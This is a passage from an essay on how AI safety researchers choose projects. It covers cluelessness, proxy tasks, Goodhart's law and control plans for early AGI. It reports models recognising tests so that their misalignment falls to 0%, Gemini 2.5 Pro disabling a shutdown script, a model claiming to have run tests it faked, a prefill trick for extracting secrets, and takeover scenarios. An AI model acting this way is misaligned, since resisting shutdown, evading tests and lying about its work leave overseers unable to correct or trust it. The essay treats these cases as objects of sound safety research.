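Kollin and colleagues model cluelessness by giving the agent a set of probabilities instead of one, including every probability that fits the evidence. Option A is better than option B if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set and higher under at least one. If some probabilities favour A and others favour B, the agent is clueless about which is better. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) applies the maximality rule to such cases. Under this rule, an option is permissible as long as no other option is better, so a clueless agent may choose either.

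Their worked example compares donating to a charity that provides malaria nets with donating to one that grants wishes to critically ill children. All the values are invented. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% after the wish donation, but anywhere from 30% to 80% after the net donation, because saving lives could increase the population. If p is that chance, the expected values are

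wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

nets: 10 + p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 50 = 60 − 150p, which runs from 15 down to −60

The nets are better if p is below 36% and worse if it is above, so the donor is clueless. Adding 1 to the value of saving the child doesn't change this, because the range becomes 16 to −59, which still includes 6. If the donor had considered the two options exactly equal, any small bonus would have decided between them.

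### Whether a best guess beats chance

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that making a best guess at p and acting on it, as most people would, is unjustified when the aim is to do the most good for everyone, including everyone in the far future. In *Resource guide* (2025), he warns that writers use "clueless" in several senses. His own argument rests on "unawareness", the fact that people haven't thought of many of the things that could happen.

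Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, break the argument into premises for an essay competition:

- To justify preferring one action for the sake of the impartial good, a person must expect it to have better consequences in some broad sense. A good rule of thumb isn't enough.
- People shouldn't give actions precise expected values, or force themselves to a best guess, when they understand the consequences too coarsely.
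- People do understand the consequences for the whole future too coarsely, whether they use formal models or informal judgment.

If all three are true, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

A researcher's best guess can be better than chance even if she doesn't know most of the considerations that matter. Suppose 101 equally important considerations determine whether the detection method helps, and each is equally likely to point either way. She knows only ten of them, and seven are favourable. If those ten are a random sample, the method has about a 66% chance of helping.

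Her sample of ten considerations could be worthless if it is biased. Perhaps she learned them from people who already liked such projects. She could correct for that if she knew how strong the bias was, but there may be other biases in the opposite direction, such as a fashion for clever objections. DiGiovanni thinks that judgments about the far future have this problem, and that people can't correct it because they never get feedback. He also points to past reversals, such as early warnings about advanced AI, which looked clearly good but may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it.

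In the comments on the announcement, DiGiovanni objected to precise probabilities as arbitrary, because a person picks one number over many others for no reason. A reader, Arepo, replied that any belief rests on something arbitrary if traced back far enough. Arepo also argued that precise estimates work well for short-term decisions and that long-term decisions are no different in principle. DiGiovanni also has to say where trustworthy guesses end, and *The Train to Arbitraryland*, one of the competition entries, doubts that anybody can draw that line clearly.

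A commenter on *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni's summary of his argument, made the more practical objection that people should still act on their best guess, but with less confidence, because nobody should be completely certain that the argument is right. If it is wrong, the best guess is a good guide, and if it is right, no other option is better. DiGiovanni rejects this sort of wager, but it seems reasonable for someone choosing between two safety projects. It seems less reasonable for someone whose best guess conflicts with another moral view, such as a duty to help people in need now.

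The competition drew 76 essays. In *Results*, Aldred (2026) reports that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed" and that they withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for a breakthrough. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton, have all published in defence of cluelessness, so their verdict is only modest evidence that the argument is sound.

### What bracketing ignores

Kollin and colleagues try to defend the intuition that the donor should buy the nets. They propose "bracketing", which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In the simpler version, the donor considers each beneficiary separately and excludes anyone for whom the better option is unclear. This excludes future people, which leaves 10 for the nets against 1 for the wish.

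The simple version can go badly wrong. In one example, option A gives Ann 1, and gives 10 to either Bob or Cat depending on the toss of a coin with unknown bias. Option B gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cat gets nothing under A. B always produces 20 in total and A always produces 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob and which is better for Cat, so the simple version ignores them both and favours A, which is better for Ann. The version that Kollin and colleagues prefer uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so it favours B.

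In his plainer account, also titled *Bracketing cluelessness*, Clifton presents bracketing as a rival theory of how to make altruistic decisions, not a shortcut to the highest expected value, and he isn't fully convinced by it. It still lacks a satisfactory way to handle a series of decisions over time. One commenter worries that people who bracket out a subject will never learn enough about it to stop being clueless. One of the competition's judges doubts that the best-justified versions will give any guidance, because a donation is good for some future people and bad for others, and the balance is unclear.

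A different proposal, by Magnus Vinding, shared second place in the competition. It replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of preference. The example formula takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths, so that a result beyond 1 or −1 means the ranges don't overlap. For the donation example, nets against wish, this gives

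(−22.5 − 6) / (37.5 + 0) = −0.76

which favours the wish charity fairly strongly. Bracketing favours the nets. Two serious attempts to guide a clueless donor therefore give opposite advice in the field's standard example, at least with these invented numbers.

Clifton changed his work because of these arguments. He was executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explains that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of work to reduce s-risks. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* compares his reasons to Karnofsky's. However, Karnofsky thinks his own work is slightly more likely to help than harm, and Clifton no longer thought he could say that about his.

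He stayed part-time at first to help with the transition, and took a part-time job at a funder, Polaris Ventures, leading its grants for animal welfare and helping with those for AI. He thought animal welfare work was more likely to be justified, but that cluelessness might undermine it too. The centre's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view about s-risk work, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors took the arguments seriously but kept the centre's mission.

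### The argument for trying less hard

*A simple argument for trying less hard* starts from the same uncertainty. People who work on the long-term future are unsure whether they are helping or harming, so they should take great care to reason well. The paper argues that trying very hard distorts their reasoning, because it encourages them to justify what they are already doing and leaves less time to question it. So, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

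The second step assumes that careful thought can reveal whether a project is harmful. If DiGiovanni is right about the far future, careful thought can't reveal this, so there is no point in protecting one's judgment for that purpose. The argument works best when the sign is uncertain but can be partly discovered, for example when a researcher could find out whether developers misread her tool.

The third step has the least support. A footnote calls it well known in psychology but cites no study, and adds that an AI model, Opus 4.8, wrote the sentence. The essay also appeals to active inference, a theory that treats beliefs and desires as expectations about the world, which makes wanting something hard to separate from believing it. A commenter replied that beliefs are about what is already true and wants are about what isn't. Effort may also not be the cause, since someone can work long hours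 looking for flaws in her own project, while someone who works short hours may be too attached to hers to look.

If effort distorts judgment, the case for easing off depends on how much. Suppose the researcher eases off and produces a fifth less. She breaks even if the share of benefit left after subtracting expected harm, 2p − 1, rises by a quarter, where p is her chance of helping. That chance would have to rise from 51% to 51.25%, from 60% to 62.5%, or from 90% to 100%. The argument for easing off is therefore strong for people whose chance of helping is near 50% and weak for people with good evidence that they are helping, which fits the essay's claim that it applies much more to long-term work than to global health. Nobody has measured whether easing off improves the odds by even a quarter of a percentage point.

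These arguments are not a reason to stop work altogether, because doing nothing has effects too. If a project has a 49% chance of making the world worse than it would otherwise be, dropping it has a 51% chance of doing so. Clifton lists "do nothing" as one of the permissible options for a fully clueless donor, but doesn't single it out as safe.

### Whether near-term goals escape the problem

A researcher with a near-term goal can know whether she achieved it. For example, she can check whether her method detects when a model recognises that it is being tested. But she chose the goal because she expected it to help prevent a catastrophe, and success doesn't show that it will. Her theory of change may leave out the ways her method could do harm.

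Aiming for nearer-term results makes it somewhat easier to tell whether a project helps or harms. Wiblin thinks that in 20 to 50 years people could look back and be about 60% confident that work such as interpretability or better security had been for the best, if it mattered at all. Karnofsky roughly agrees about smaller aims, but he says that most people who go into AI want to affect the long-run future. Those who want a small and reliably positive impact should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animal welfare. Focusing on the near term helps only people who value the near-term result for its own sake.

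Bracketing doesn't automatically favour near-term AI safety goals either. A commenter on Clifton's account pointed out that AI might soon kill the people who receive malaria nets, so AI risk is also a near-term concern. The reply was that somebody would still have to identify a particular project that lowers this risk on balance and show that it helps those people more than the alternatives do. Clifton also warns that people who use bracketing still need to consider knock-on effects. For example, saving lives may increase meat-eating and therefore suffering on farms.

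With a near-term goal, the researcher can test for some of the ways her project might do harm. She could give developers her detection results and see whether they become more confident in a model than the evidence warrants. She could also ask whether another team has dropped a promising method to copy hers, or whether a company has used her work to release a model sooner. If she plans these checks before she starts, she may find evidence of harm while she can still change course. The checks won't show whether human control of AI is good in the long run, but that question affects most of her alternatives in AI safety too, so it matters less for choosing among them.

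## Arguments for near-term goals and theories of change

A researcher can check whether her project has met its near-term goal, although meeting it doesn't show whether the project helps in the long run. This feedback may improve her judgment of projects more than guessing at their total impact would, depending on the steps between the goal and the final outcome.

### Working backwards and working forwards

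To build a theory of change backwards, she starts from the final outcome and keeps asking what it would require. For the detection method, the chain might run like this:

1. People keep control of advanced AI systems.
2. That requires developers not to use a system that would act against them.
3. So they must be able to recognise such a system, and be willing to hold it back.
4. To recognise it, they need tests that predict how it will behave in real use.
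5. Those tests work only if the system can't tell that it is in one, or if people can see when it can.
6. She can build a method that detects this in today's models.

By writing the chain down, she can see what her project doesn't supply. Step 3 needs developers who are willing to hold a system back, and no detection method will make them willing. The chain is her table of probabilities without the numbers, so she can overlook steps and alternative routes here too.

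A researcher who works forwards starts from what she can already do. If she is good at training small classifiers on a model's internal activity, for example, she might try them on various models, see what they detect, and follow whatever looks promising. She will rarely be stuck, but nothing in this approach steers her towards problems that matter.

Working backwards from the goal has succeeded on some famous mathematical problems but would have failed on others. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem, which had resisted proof for about 350 years, would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles then had a problem whose solution would prove the theorem, and he worked on it for about seven years. The ancient problem of squaring the circle was to construct, with ruler and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in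 1882 that this is impossible, using algebra and analysis that mathematicians had mostly developed for other purposes. A Greek geometer who worked backwards from the problem would have ended up with smaller ruler-and-compass problems, and solving them wouldn't have helped.

Wiles could work backwards from Fermat's Last Theorem because Ribet had just proved the missing step, that the theorem would follow from the modularity conjecture for elliptic curves. People who disagree about theories of change in AI safety often disagree about whether anyone can yet state the steps between current research and the final goal.

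### From a theory of change to a proxy task

Neel Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind whose procedure appeared in the opening example. The team moved towards it after spending the first half of 2024 improving the technical scores of one method, sparse autoencoders, and learning little from that. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after publication, Nanda describes choosing projects through a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help advanced AI go well. The first filter works backwards from that outcome and keeps what is on the critical path, meaning work that other progress depends on. The next keeps what interpretability researchers can do better than others. The last works forwards from what is tractable and keeps what they can study on today's models.

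One theory of change can lead to several North Stars. Suppose the plan is to catch an AI system that is secretly working against its developers. One North Star is to uncover hidden goals in future systems. As a proxy task, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group, which doesn't know the goal, tries to find it. Another North Star is to detect deception. A proxy task could be to collect cases in which a model lied spontaneously, for example by claiming to have run tests it had faked, and see whether a detector catches them.

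The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would really change your mind about progress towards the North Star. The researcher might plan to build a detector that separates test transcripts from real conversations with a score of 0.95. Before starting, she should ask whether that score would make her trust next year's safety tests more, because once she has it she will want the answer to be yes. The answer would be no if the detector had learned only what test transcripts usually look like, and nothing about what the model recognises.

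The Google DeepMind team's main example of a proxy that passes comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. That result would change most people's minds about whether the method can help with future models. However, the subtracted pattern might include something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case the intervention caused the behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers have to check for it.

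Once the team has a proxy task, it tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. In follow-up work, Palisade, another research group, found that some of the Codex coding models still occasionally resisted, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

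### Exploring for a fixed time

In curiosity-driven projects, researchers choose a proxy task only when the time limit is up. The team recommends starting somewhere likely to contain useful surprises, such as real cases of deception by current models, and reviewing the findings every few days. The proxy can be a simple prediction, as long as it doesn't depend on interpretability jargon. "This change will make the model blackmail people more often" is better evidence than a claim that an internal feature is meaningful. If researchers find nothing to predict, they can extend the time once before moving on, perhaps to another approach to the same problem.

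The case for the team's two-week target depends on how quickly good directions show promise. In half a year, the researcher could explore thirteen directions for two weeks each or one direction for 26 weeks. Even if the long exploration always reveals whether a direction is good, the short ones will find more good directions on average, as long as a good direction has more than a 1 in 13 chance of showing promise within two weeks. This is true however rare good directions are, although it ignores false leads and the time needed to follow up real ones. Experiments on a model's internals probably meet this condition, but a theory of agency probably doesn't. The team accepts that some kinds of research need longer periods.

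Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet work, relies less on proxy tasks, which it finds useful as a final check but not much help during the research. One of its projects began with the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is, and the researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found an internal pattern they could test. Nanda's team thinks that insisting on a proxy from the start might have ended that project. It attributes the group's success partly to good judgment about which leads to follow and partly to early access, which few researchers have, to new models where almost any exploration finds something.

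### When a goal picks better projects than an estimate

Suppose the researcher ranks several projects by some criterion and takes the top one. If the projects' true values and their scores on the criterion follow a joint normal distribution, her expected gain over picking at random is

gain = correlation × spread of true values × average highest draw

The correlation is between the criterion and true impact, and the spread is the standard deviation of the true values. The last factor is the expected value of the highest of several random draws from a standard normal distribution, one per project. It is 0.85 for three projects and 1.54 for ten. The spread and the number of projects don't depend on the criterion she uses, so the criterion with the higher correlation selects better projects.

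An impact estimate is the true value plus error, and its correlation with the true value is the square root of its reliability. A near-term goal can go wrong in two places. Projects that achieve the goal may not have much impact, and she may measure their success on the goal badly. If the measurement error has nothing to do with impact,

correlation for a goal = link × √(measurement reliability)

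where the link is the correlation between how well a project really achieves the goal and its true impact. So the goal selects better projects if

link > √(reliability of the estimate / reliability of the measurement)

The earlier worked example gave a reliability of 0.29 for estimates of two projects that shared four of their six factors, and 0.12 when they shared none. If she can measure success on the goal with a reliability of 0.9, the link has to exceed about 0.57 to beat the better estimate and about 0.37 to beat the worse one. In that example the natural logs of the true values had a standard deviation of 1, so for the best-scoring of ten projects the gains look like this:

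| Criterion | Correlation with true impact | Typical value of the top pick (median project = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 4.7 |
| Goal with a link of 0.8 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Estimate, four factors shared | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| Goal with a link of 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Estimate, no factors shared | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Goal with a link of 0.3 | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| Picking at random | 0 | 1 |

A measurement reliability of 0.9 is only plausible for projects she has already tried. If she has to choose before trying them, she must rank them by a forecast of how well each will do. With a forecast reliability of 0.5, the link would have to exceed 0.77 or 0.49. Short trials are valuable partly because they replace the forecast with a measurement. She could learn something about the detection method's prospects in two weeks, but she would still be guessing about the theory of agency after that long.

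The bigger difficulty is that nobody has measured how strongly success on the near-term goal correlates with a better final outcome. A researcher has to guess, and this kind of guess made impact estimates unreliable in the first place. Long chains of steps make the problem worse. If each step affects the next and nothing else connects them, the correlations multiply, so three steps with correlations of 0.8 give an overall correlation of 0.51, which is already too weak to beat the better estimate.

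The link can also be negative. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance the link is 0.7, and a 30% chance it is −0.3 because developers would trust a working detector too much. The gain is proportional to the link, so she can use the average, 0.4. The goal then beats the worse estimate but not the better one.

Goals still have an advantage here, because she needs only one guess about the link for all the projects aimed at the same goal, while estimating total impact takes a new set of guesses for each project. She can put more effort into that one guess, ask other people to criticize it, and check part of it. If the methods that best suppressed test recognition in older models were also the best on newer ones, the step from proxy task to North Star is fairly strong, though the step from North Star to the fate of humanity remains a guess.

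She can also use both criteria. If the errors in the better estimate are independent of the errors in a goal with a link of 0.5, the best weighted combination has a correlation of about 0.64 with true impact, higher than either alone. Her typical pick would then be worth about 2.7 times the median project. The errors are probably less independent than this assumes when the same person makes both guesses.

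### Goodhart's law

The link may also weaken once she starts using it. Goodhart's law holds that once people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

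Ordinary selection explains some of this. If the goal and impact have a correlation of 0.5 and measurement is perfect, the best of ten projects scores 1.54 standard deviations above average on the goal, and its expected impact is 0.77 above average. The best of a thousand scores 3.24, with an expected impact of 1.62. Choosing from more projects widens the gap between score and expected impact, but the project with the higher score still has the higher expected impact.

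Optimising a single project is riskier. Suppose the researcher makes hundreds of small changes to her detector and keeps each one that raises its score. Changes that exploit quirks of the test data may be the easiest to find. The link was 0.5 across different projects, but it could be close to zero across these changes, and months of rising scores would then be very weak evidence that the detector had improved.

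The team recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxies. This means asking how a proxy could stop matching what they care about, trying the method on different data, and replacing the proxy if it no longer tracks the North Star. It also helps to keep one measure that they don't optimize for. In the Sonnet work, it was reasonable to adjust the intervention until the model stopped treating the situation as a test. But adjusting it until the model misbehaved more would have ruined the experiment, because the researchers wanted to learn the rate of misbehaviour.

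These checks work less well when the North Star concerns models that don't exist yet. In the comments on the team's proposal, one reader discussed a trick that is good at extracting secrets from current models. The researcher writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The reader expected this to stop working on smarter models because they would recognize the trick, and suggested testing such methods on models deliberately trained to recognize it. Someone replied that this approach was acceptable for testing one specific weakness, but that they preferred real models for open-ended exploration because artificial ones have their own quirks. The researcher could also freeze her detector now and run it unchanged on each new model. If its performance collapses, she will learn that the proxy was drifting, though perhaps a year late.

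### Discoveries that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objects to the whole approach, arguing in the same comments that theories of change steer people away from important science, which usually comes from open-ended curiosity. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, while considering only plans that would pay off within ten years.

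It is hard to know how much the examples prove, because people remember Newton and Darwin for succeeding, and nobody has counted the equally curious people whose work led nowhere. Newton himself spent years on alchemy. But Ngo's argument doesn't require curiosity to succeed often. If a few discoveries account for most of the value of research, and nobody can identify them in advance, then both impact estimates and near-term goals correlate poorly with true impact for the most valuable research.

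Nanda's team concedes that this may be right, and that some of the field should do undirected work. But it expects the field to have too much curiosity-driven research, because researchers enjoy it, so it wants more researchers to move to directed work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability. That is a small group, but the right size depends on how valuable the alternatives are, which is disputed.

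Two other replies defend deeper research within interpretability. In a workshop response to Nanda, *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) compares the field's situation to a 17th-century transformation of Venice's Murano glassworks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) thinks it is still worth trying to understand neural networks completely, because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. Nanda's team, by contrast, has given up on nearly complete understanding and doesn't think it is necessary.

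Another commenter pointed out that the desire to uncover deep truths also drove much of the progress in AI that now worries people. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that researchers set this aim aside when they began to pursue measurable performance. He admitted that such explanations are easy to fit to history in hindsight.

### Whether marginal improvements add up

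Ngo's complaint extends well beyond interpretability, to work such as capability evaluations, demonstrations of alarming behaviour, and forecasting. He thinks his generation of AI safety researchers has become "marginalist", meaning that much of the field no longer tries to solve the problem of making AI systems share human aims. He later regretted the word because it covered two different complaints. One was that some work mainly aims to persuade politicians and company leaders. The other was that some work tries to make models safer, but through engineering, whereas Ngo wants science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He put Nanda's programme in the engineering group and worried that it would drift towards persuasion.

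Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that most progress in the world comes from marginal improvements. He listed several that could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, including monitoring models' written reasoning and designing controls that work even if a model is hostile. He expects such work, taken together, to reduce the risk substantially. He also noted that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people would call science.

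Shah was surprised to learn that Ngo puts the probability of doom below 50%. When a complicated situation could go either way, many things should be able to change the outcome, so Shah would expect engineering to help. Engineering wouldn't help if the world were already in one of two extreme states but nobody knew which, say with a 70% chance that everything is almost certainly fine and a 30% chance that almost nothing can prevent disaster. It also wouldn't help if people couldn't tell improvements from mistakes.

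Ngo's view is close to that last possibility. He thinks engineering work is as likely to make no difference or do harm as to help, and that only research aimed at something principled is reliably positive, though he doesn't claim that everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence. Shah thinks any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that the work reduces risk on balance. So they mostly disagree about whether the work helps or harms on balance, which a proxy task can't settle.

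### Theories of change as excuses

In *What just happened?*, Ngo (August 2026) argues that reasoning backwards from large-scale effects helped safety researchers justify speeding up AI. The future could go in so many ways that someone who wants to do a project can nearly always find a scenario in which it helps.

His main example is the "overhang" argument. An overhang is a resource, such as computer chips or known techniques, that developers could use but haven't yet. Progress might jump when they do. Researchers argued that it was safer to use up one such resource now, because progress would then be slower and smoother later. The argument works only if something else limits progress later. According to Ngo, people used it to support better algorithms, more investment, and drawing more ability out of existing models. Each case could look reasonable by itself, but together they left almost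 nothing that could limit progress.

Another example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo recalls people justifying it roughly on the grounds that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers who cared about safety joined. He describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought a lot of money into AI. Ngo argues that people who often produce the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with much power. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and thinks nobody can work that out reliably. Paul Christiano, who worked on related methods at OpenAI, has argued that those methods mattered less to ChatGPT than critics think.

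A proxy task offers little protection against this. WebGPT's researchers could have correctly found that browsing made answers more accurate and still have been wrong about the steps above that. It might help to follow Ngo's suggestion that people publicly state which beliefs a decision rests on, and then either admit when one proves false or say that they have changed their reasons. The researcher could do this with her chain. For the detection method, she might write that by the end of next year at least one company will delay a release because of such a result. If no company does, she can't quietly switch to a different reason for the work.

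Ngo's own view is that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have integrity. These two criteria are easier to judge than effects on the distant future, but they are proxies too, and how strongly they correlate with good outcomes is also a guess.

### Searching where the light is

Ngo thinks the field reasons backwards too much, while John Wentworth, who is unhappy with much of the same research, thinks it does so too little. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares AI safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth argues that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, even though solving them won't remove any likely obstacle to human survival.

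He attributes this partly to selection, using the example of two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice tries to get AI systems to reveal what they know even when people can't check it. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces some small results, and keeps his funding.

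This kind of selection can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and that after a year 5% of the first group and 80% of the second have results. If only people with results stay, 5 remain on the hard problem and 80 on the easy one, so 94% of the field now works on the easy problem. This outcome doesn't depend on which problem is more valuable, and Wentworth accepts that it could happen even if the easy problem were the right one to work on.

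His other explanation is psychological. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would undermine most methods that learn from feedback. She sees no way to begin, flinches, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she says the easier work will make useful marginal progress, or will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the hard part. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he believes can see a way into the hard problems, and letting them form a largely separate community.

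One later reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is correctly prioritising tractable problems, because a problem that is ten times as important but fifty times less likely to be solved is a worse choice. The reviewer also disliked Wentworth's speculation about his opponents' mental failings and said he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people entering the field. Another reviewer found the essay's account of selection and flinching insightful but objected to its demand that everyone confront the central problem, arguing that people with good judgment can also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

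The tractability reply holds only if partial progress has value. If AI systems will escape control unless somebody solves the hard problem, then easy work that doesn't help solve it has no value, however likely it is to succeed. But Shah believes that marginal improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and if that is true, Bob may be doing more good than Alice. The evidence doesn't settle which view is right, and researchers who interpret it differently will judge the same theory of change differently.

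Wentworth identifies a weakness in proxy tasks. Nanda's last filter keeps only what people can study on today's models, and he sets a time limit after which they should drop approaches that show no progress, so his procedure would exclude Alice just as funders would. Carol's excuses are also hard to tell apart from an honest theory of change, because "this simpler version will help" is sometimes true. The researcher could spend her first two weeks on the harder version of her problem, which she would rather avoid, where a model knows about her detector and tries to fool it. If she makes no progress, she can still go back to the easier version and tell her funder what it leaves out.

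## Arguments for matching plans to capability levels

The easy version of the researcher's detector assumes that the model isn't trying to fool it. How much this assumption matters depends on how capable models are when developers start to rely on the detector. A model can't hide from the detector without knowing about it, but might be able to after reading the published paper. People who match plans to capability levels ask which systems each method will still work on.

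### Finding the level where a method fails

A researcher building a detector for when a model recognises a test first names the system it is for, a model that its developer is about to release or trust with important work. She then writes down her method's assumptions, which are that the model leaves some readable trace when it recognises a test and cannot suppress that trace. Finally, she looks for the capability level at which these assumptions stop being true, perhaps when models understand such detectors and can control their own internal activity well enough to defeat them.

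Matching a plan to a capability level can rule a project out. If a method fails at a capability level below the one where anyone would need it, its results on today's models don't matter. More often, the researcher learns that the method works over a limited range of capabilities and that something else is needed above that range.

Good results so far don't show how hard alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) could turn out to be. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is quite positive about the alignment of current models. It expects developers to succeed if all that remains is to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, but says the problem could well be harder than that.

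### Bumpers and their ceiling

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes a plan for early AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means systems with the ability of a human expert in at least some key fields. He compares the plan to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters, and he expects it to stop working at some higher level of capability. Developers would train an early AGI model with existing methods and check it for misalignment in half a dozen or so largely independent ways. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would also keep watching the model after release.

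Bowman's hypothesis is that this process will fairly soon produce a model that passes, and that a model that passes is very likely to be aligned. If aligned models always pass, Bayes' rule gives

chance that a passing model is aligned = a / (a + (1 − a) × q)

where a is the chance that an attempt at training produces an aligned model, and q is the chance that a misaligned one gets past every check. Suppose a is 50% and each of six checks misses 40% of misaligned models. If the checks fail independently, q is 0.4 to the sixth power, or 0.4%, and a passing model is aligned 99.6% of the time. If they all miss the same models, q is 40% and the figure drops to 71%.

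Both parts of the hypothesis weaken as systems improve. Existing training methods may work less well on systems that reason much better than people, which would lower a, the chance that an attempt produces an aligned model. Systems that are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety may find ways past the checks that no human tester would have thought of, which would raise q, the chance that a misaligned model passes. If a falls to 5% and q rises to 40%, only 12% of passing models would be aligned. The developers might not notice, because 43% of attempts would still pass, compared with 50% in the good case.

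Repeated attempts also make the checks less reliable, since each round favours models that the checks fail to catch. Bowman thinks excellent versions of all the checks might stay reliable for thousands of rounds, but a developer with only two or three checks could be unlucky after a handful of rounds. Above the capability ceiling, he hopes AI systems at the level of human experts will do much of the safety research, so his proposal has to work well enough for people to trust those systems.

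### Plans A to E

Researchers also need to know how long the world will spend at each level. Greenblatt's plans cover a range of possibilities, from the most political will to the least:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and raise capability slowly |
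| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Use the lead for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend the lead on alignment, then hand over to AI systems quickly and perhaps messily |
| D | A small team inside a company | Whatever the team can find | Get safety research out of AI systems with limited computing power, and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

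Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, where the outcome depends heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

He also co-wrote a detailed scenario for Plan A. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Zvi quotes Greenblatt as saying that Plan A isn't likely to happen but pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. Pushing for Plan A is compatible with preparing for Plans C and D, because the best plan for governments to adopt may not be the one a given researcher's work is most likely to serve.

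The meanings of the plan letters have changed slightly since 2025. In *AI 2040*, Plan B includes sabotaging rival projects to gain time, and a new Plan S would shut down AI development completely. *AI 2040* expresses sympathy for Plan S but says that countries would be hard to persuade and that the agreement would be unstable.

### What a company could do with a few months

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2040*, also drafted an alignment roadmap for Plan C. They describe it as a very rough draft. It assumes that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors, and it sets out what the company should do at several capability thresholds:

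- At the first, AI systems speed up the labour in AI research about threefold. They are now useful for safety research, but also capable enough that secret scheming against their developers is a serious concern.
- At the second, systems are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research. By default the company should pause here, spend most of its lead making the systems trustworthy, and then hand over.
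- The last is the highest level at which people can still restrain a hostile system at a bearable cost. Greenblatt and Larsen expect it to be above the handover level but aren't sure.

Greenblatt and Larsen would pause at the handover level rather than earlier because AI systems can do more safety research by then. One of Greenblatt's estimates assumes that if AI research labour speeds up by a factor of s, safety research speeds up by s to the power 0.6. Safety research would then be 1.9 times as fast when s is 3 and 5.1 times as fast when s is 15, so a six-month pause would produce about 12 months' worth of ordinary safety research at the lower level and 30 at the higher one. However, pausing later means the company has to work for longer with systems that may be scheming. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some of that risk under Plan C.

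Redwood Research wouldn't normally build systems much more capable than top human experts before handing safety work over to AI. It expects less capable systems to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and systems that match top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. If the handover starts well, it tentatively guesses that the systems have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with about a month of lead time.

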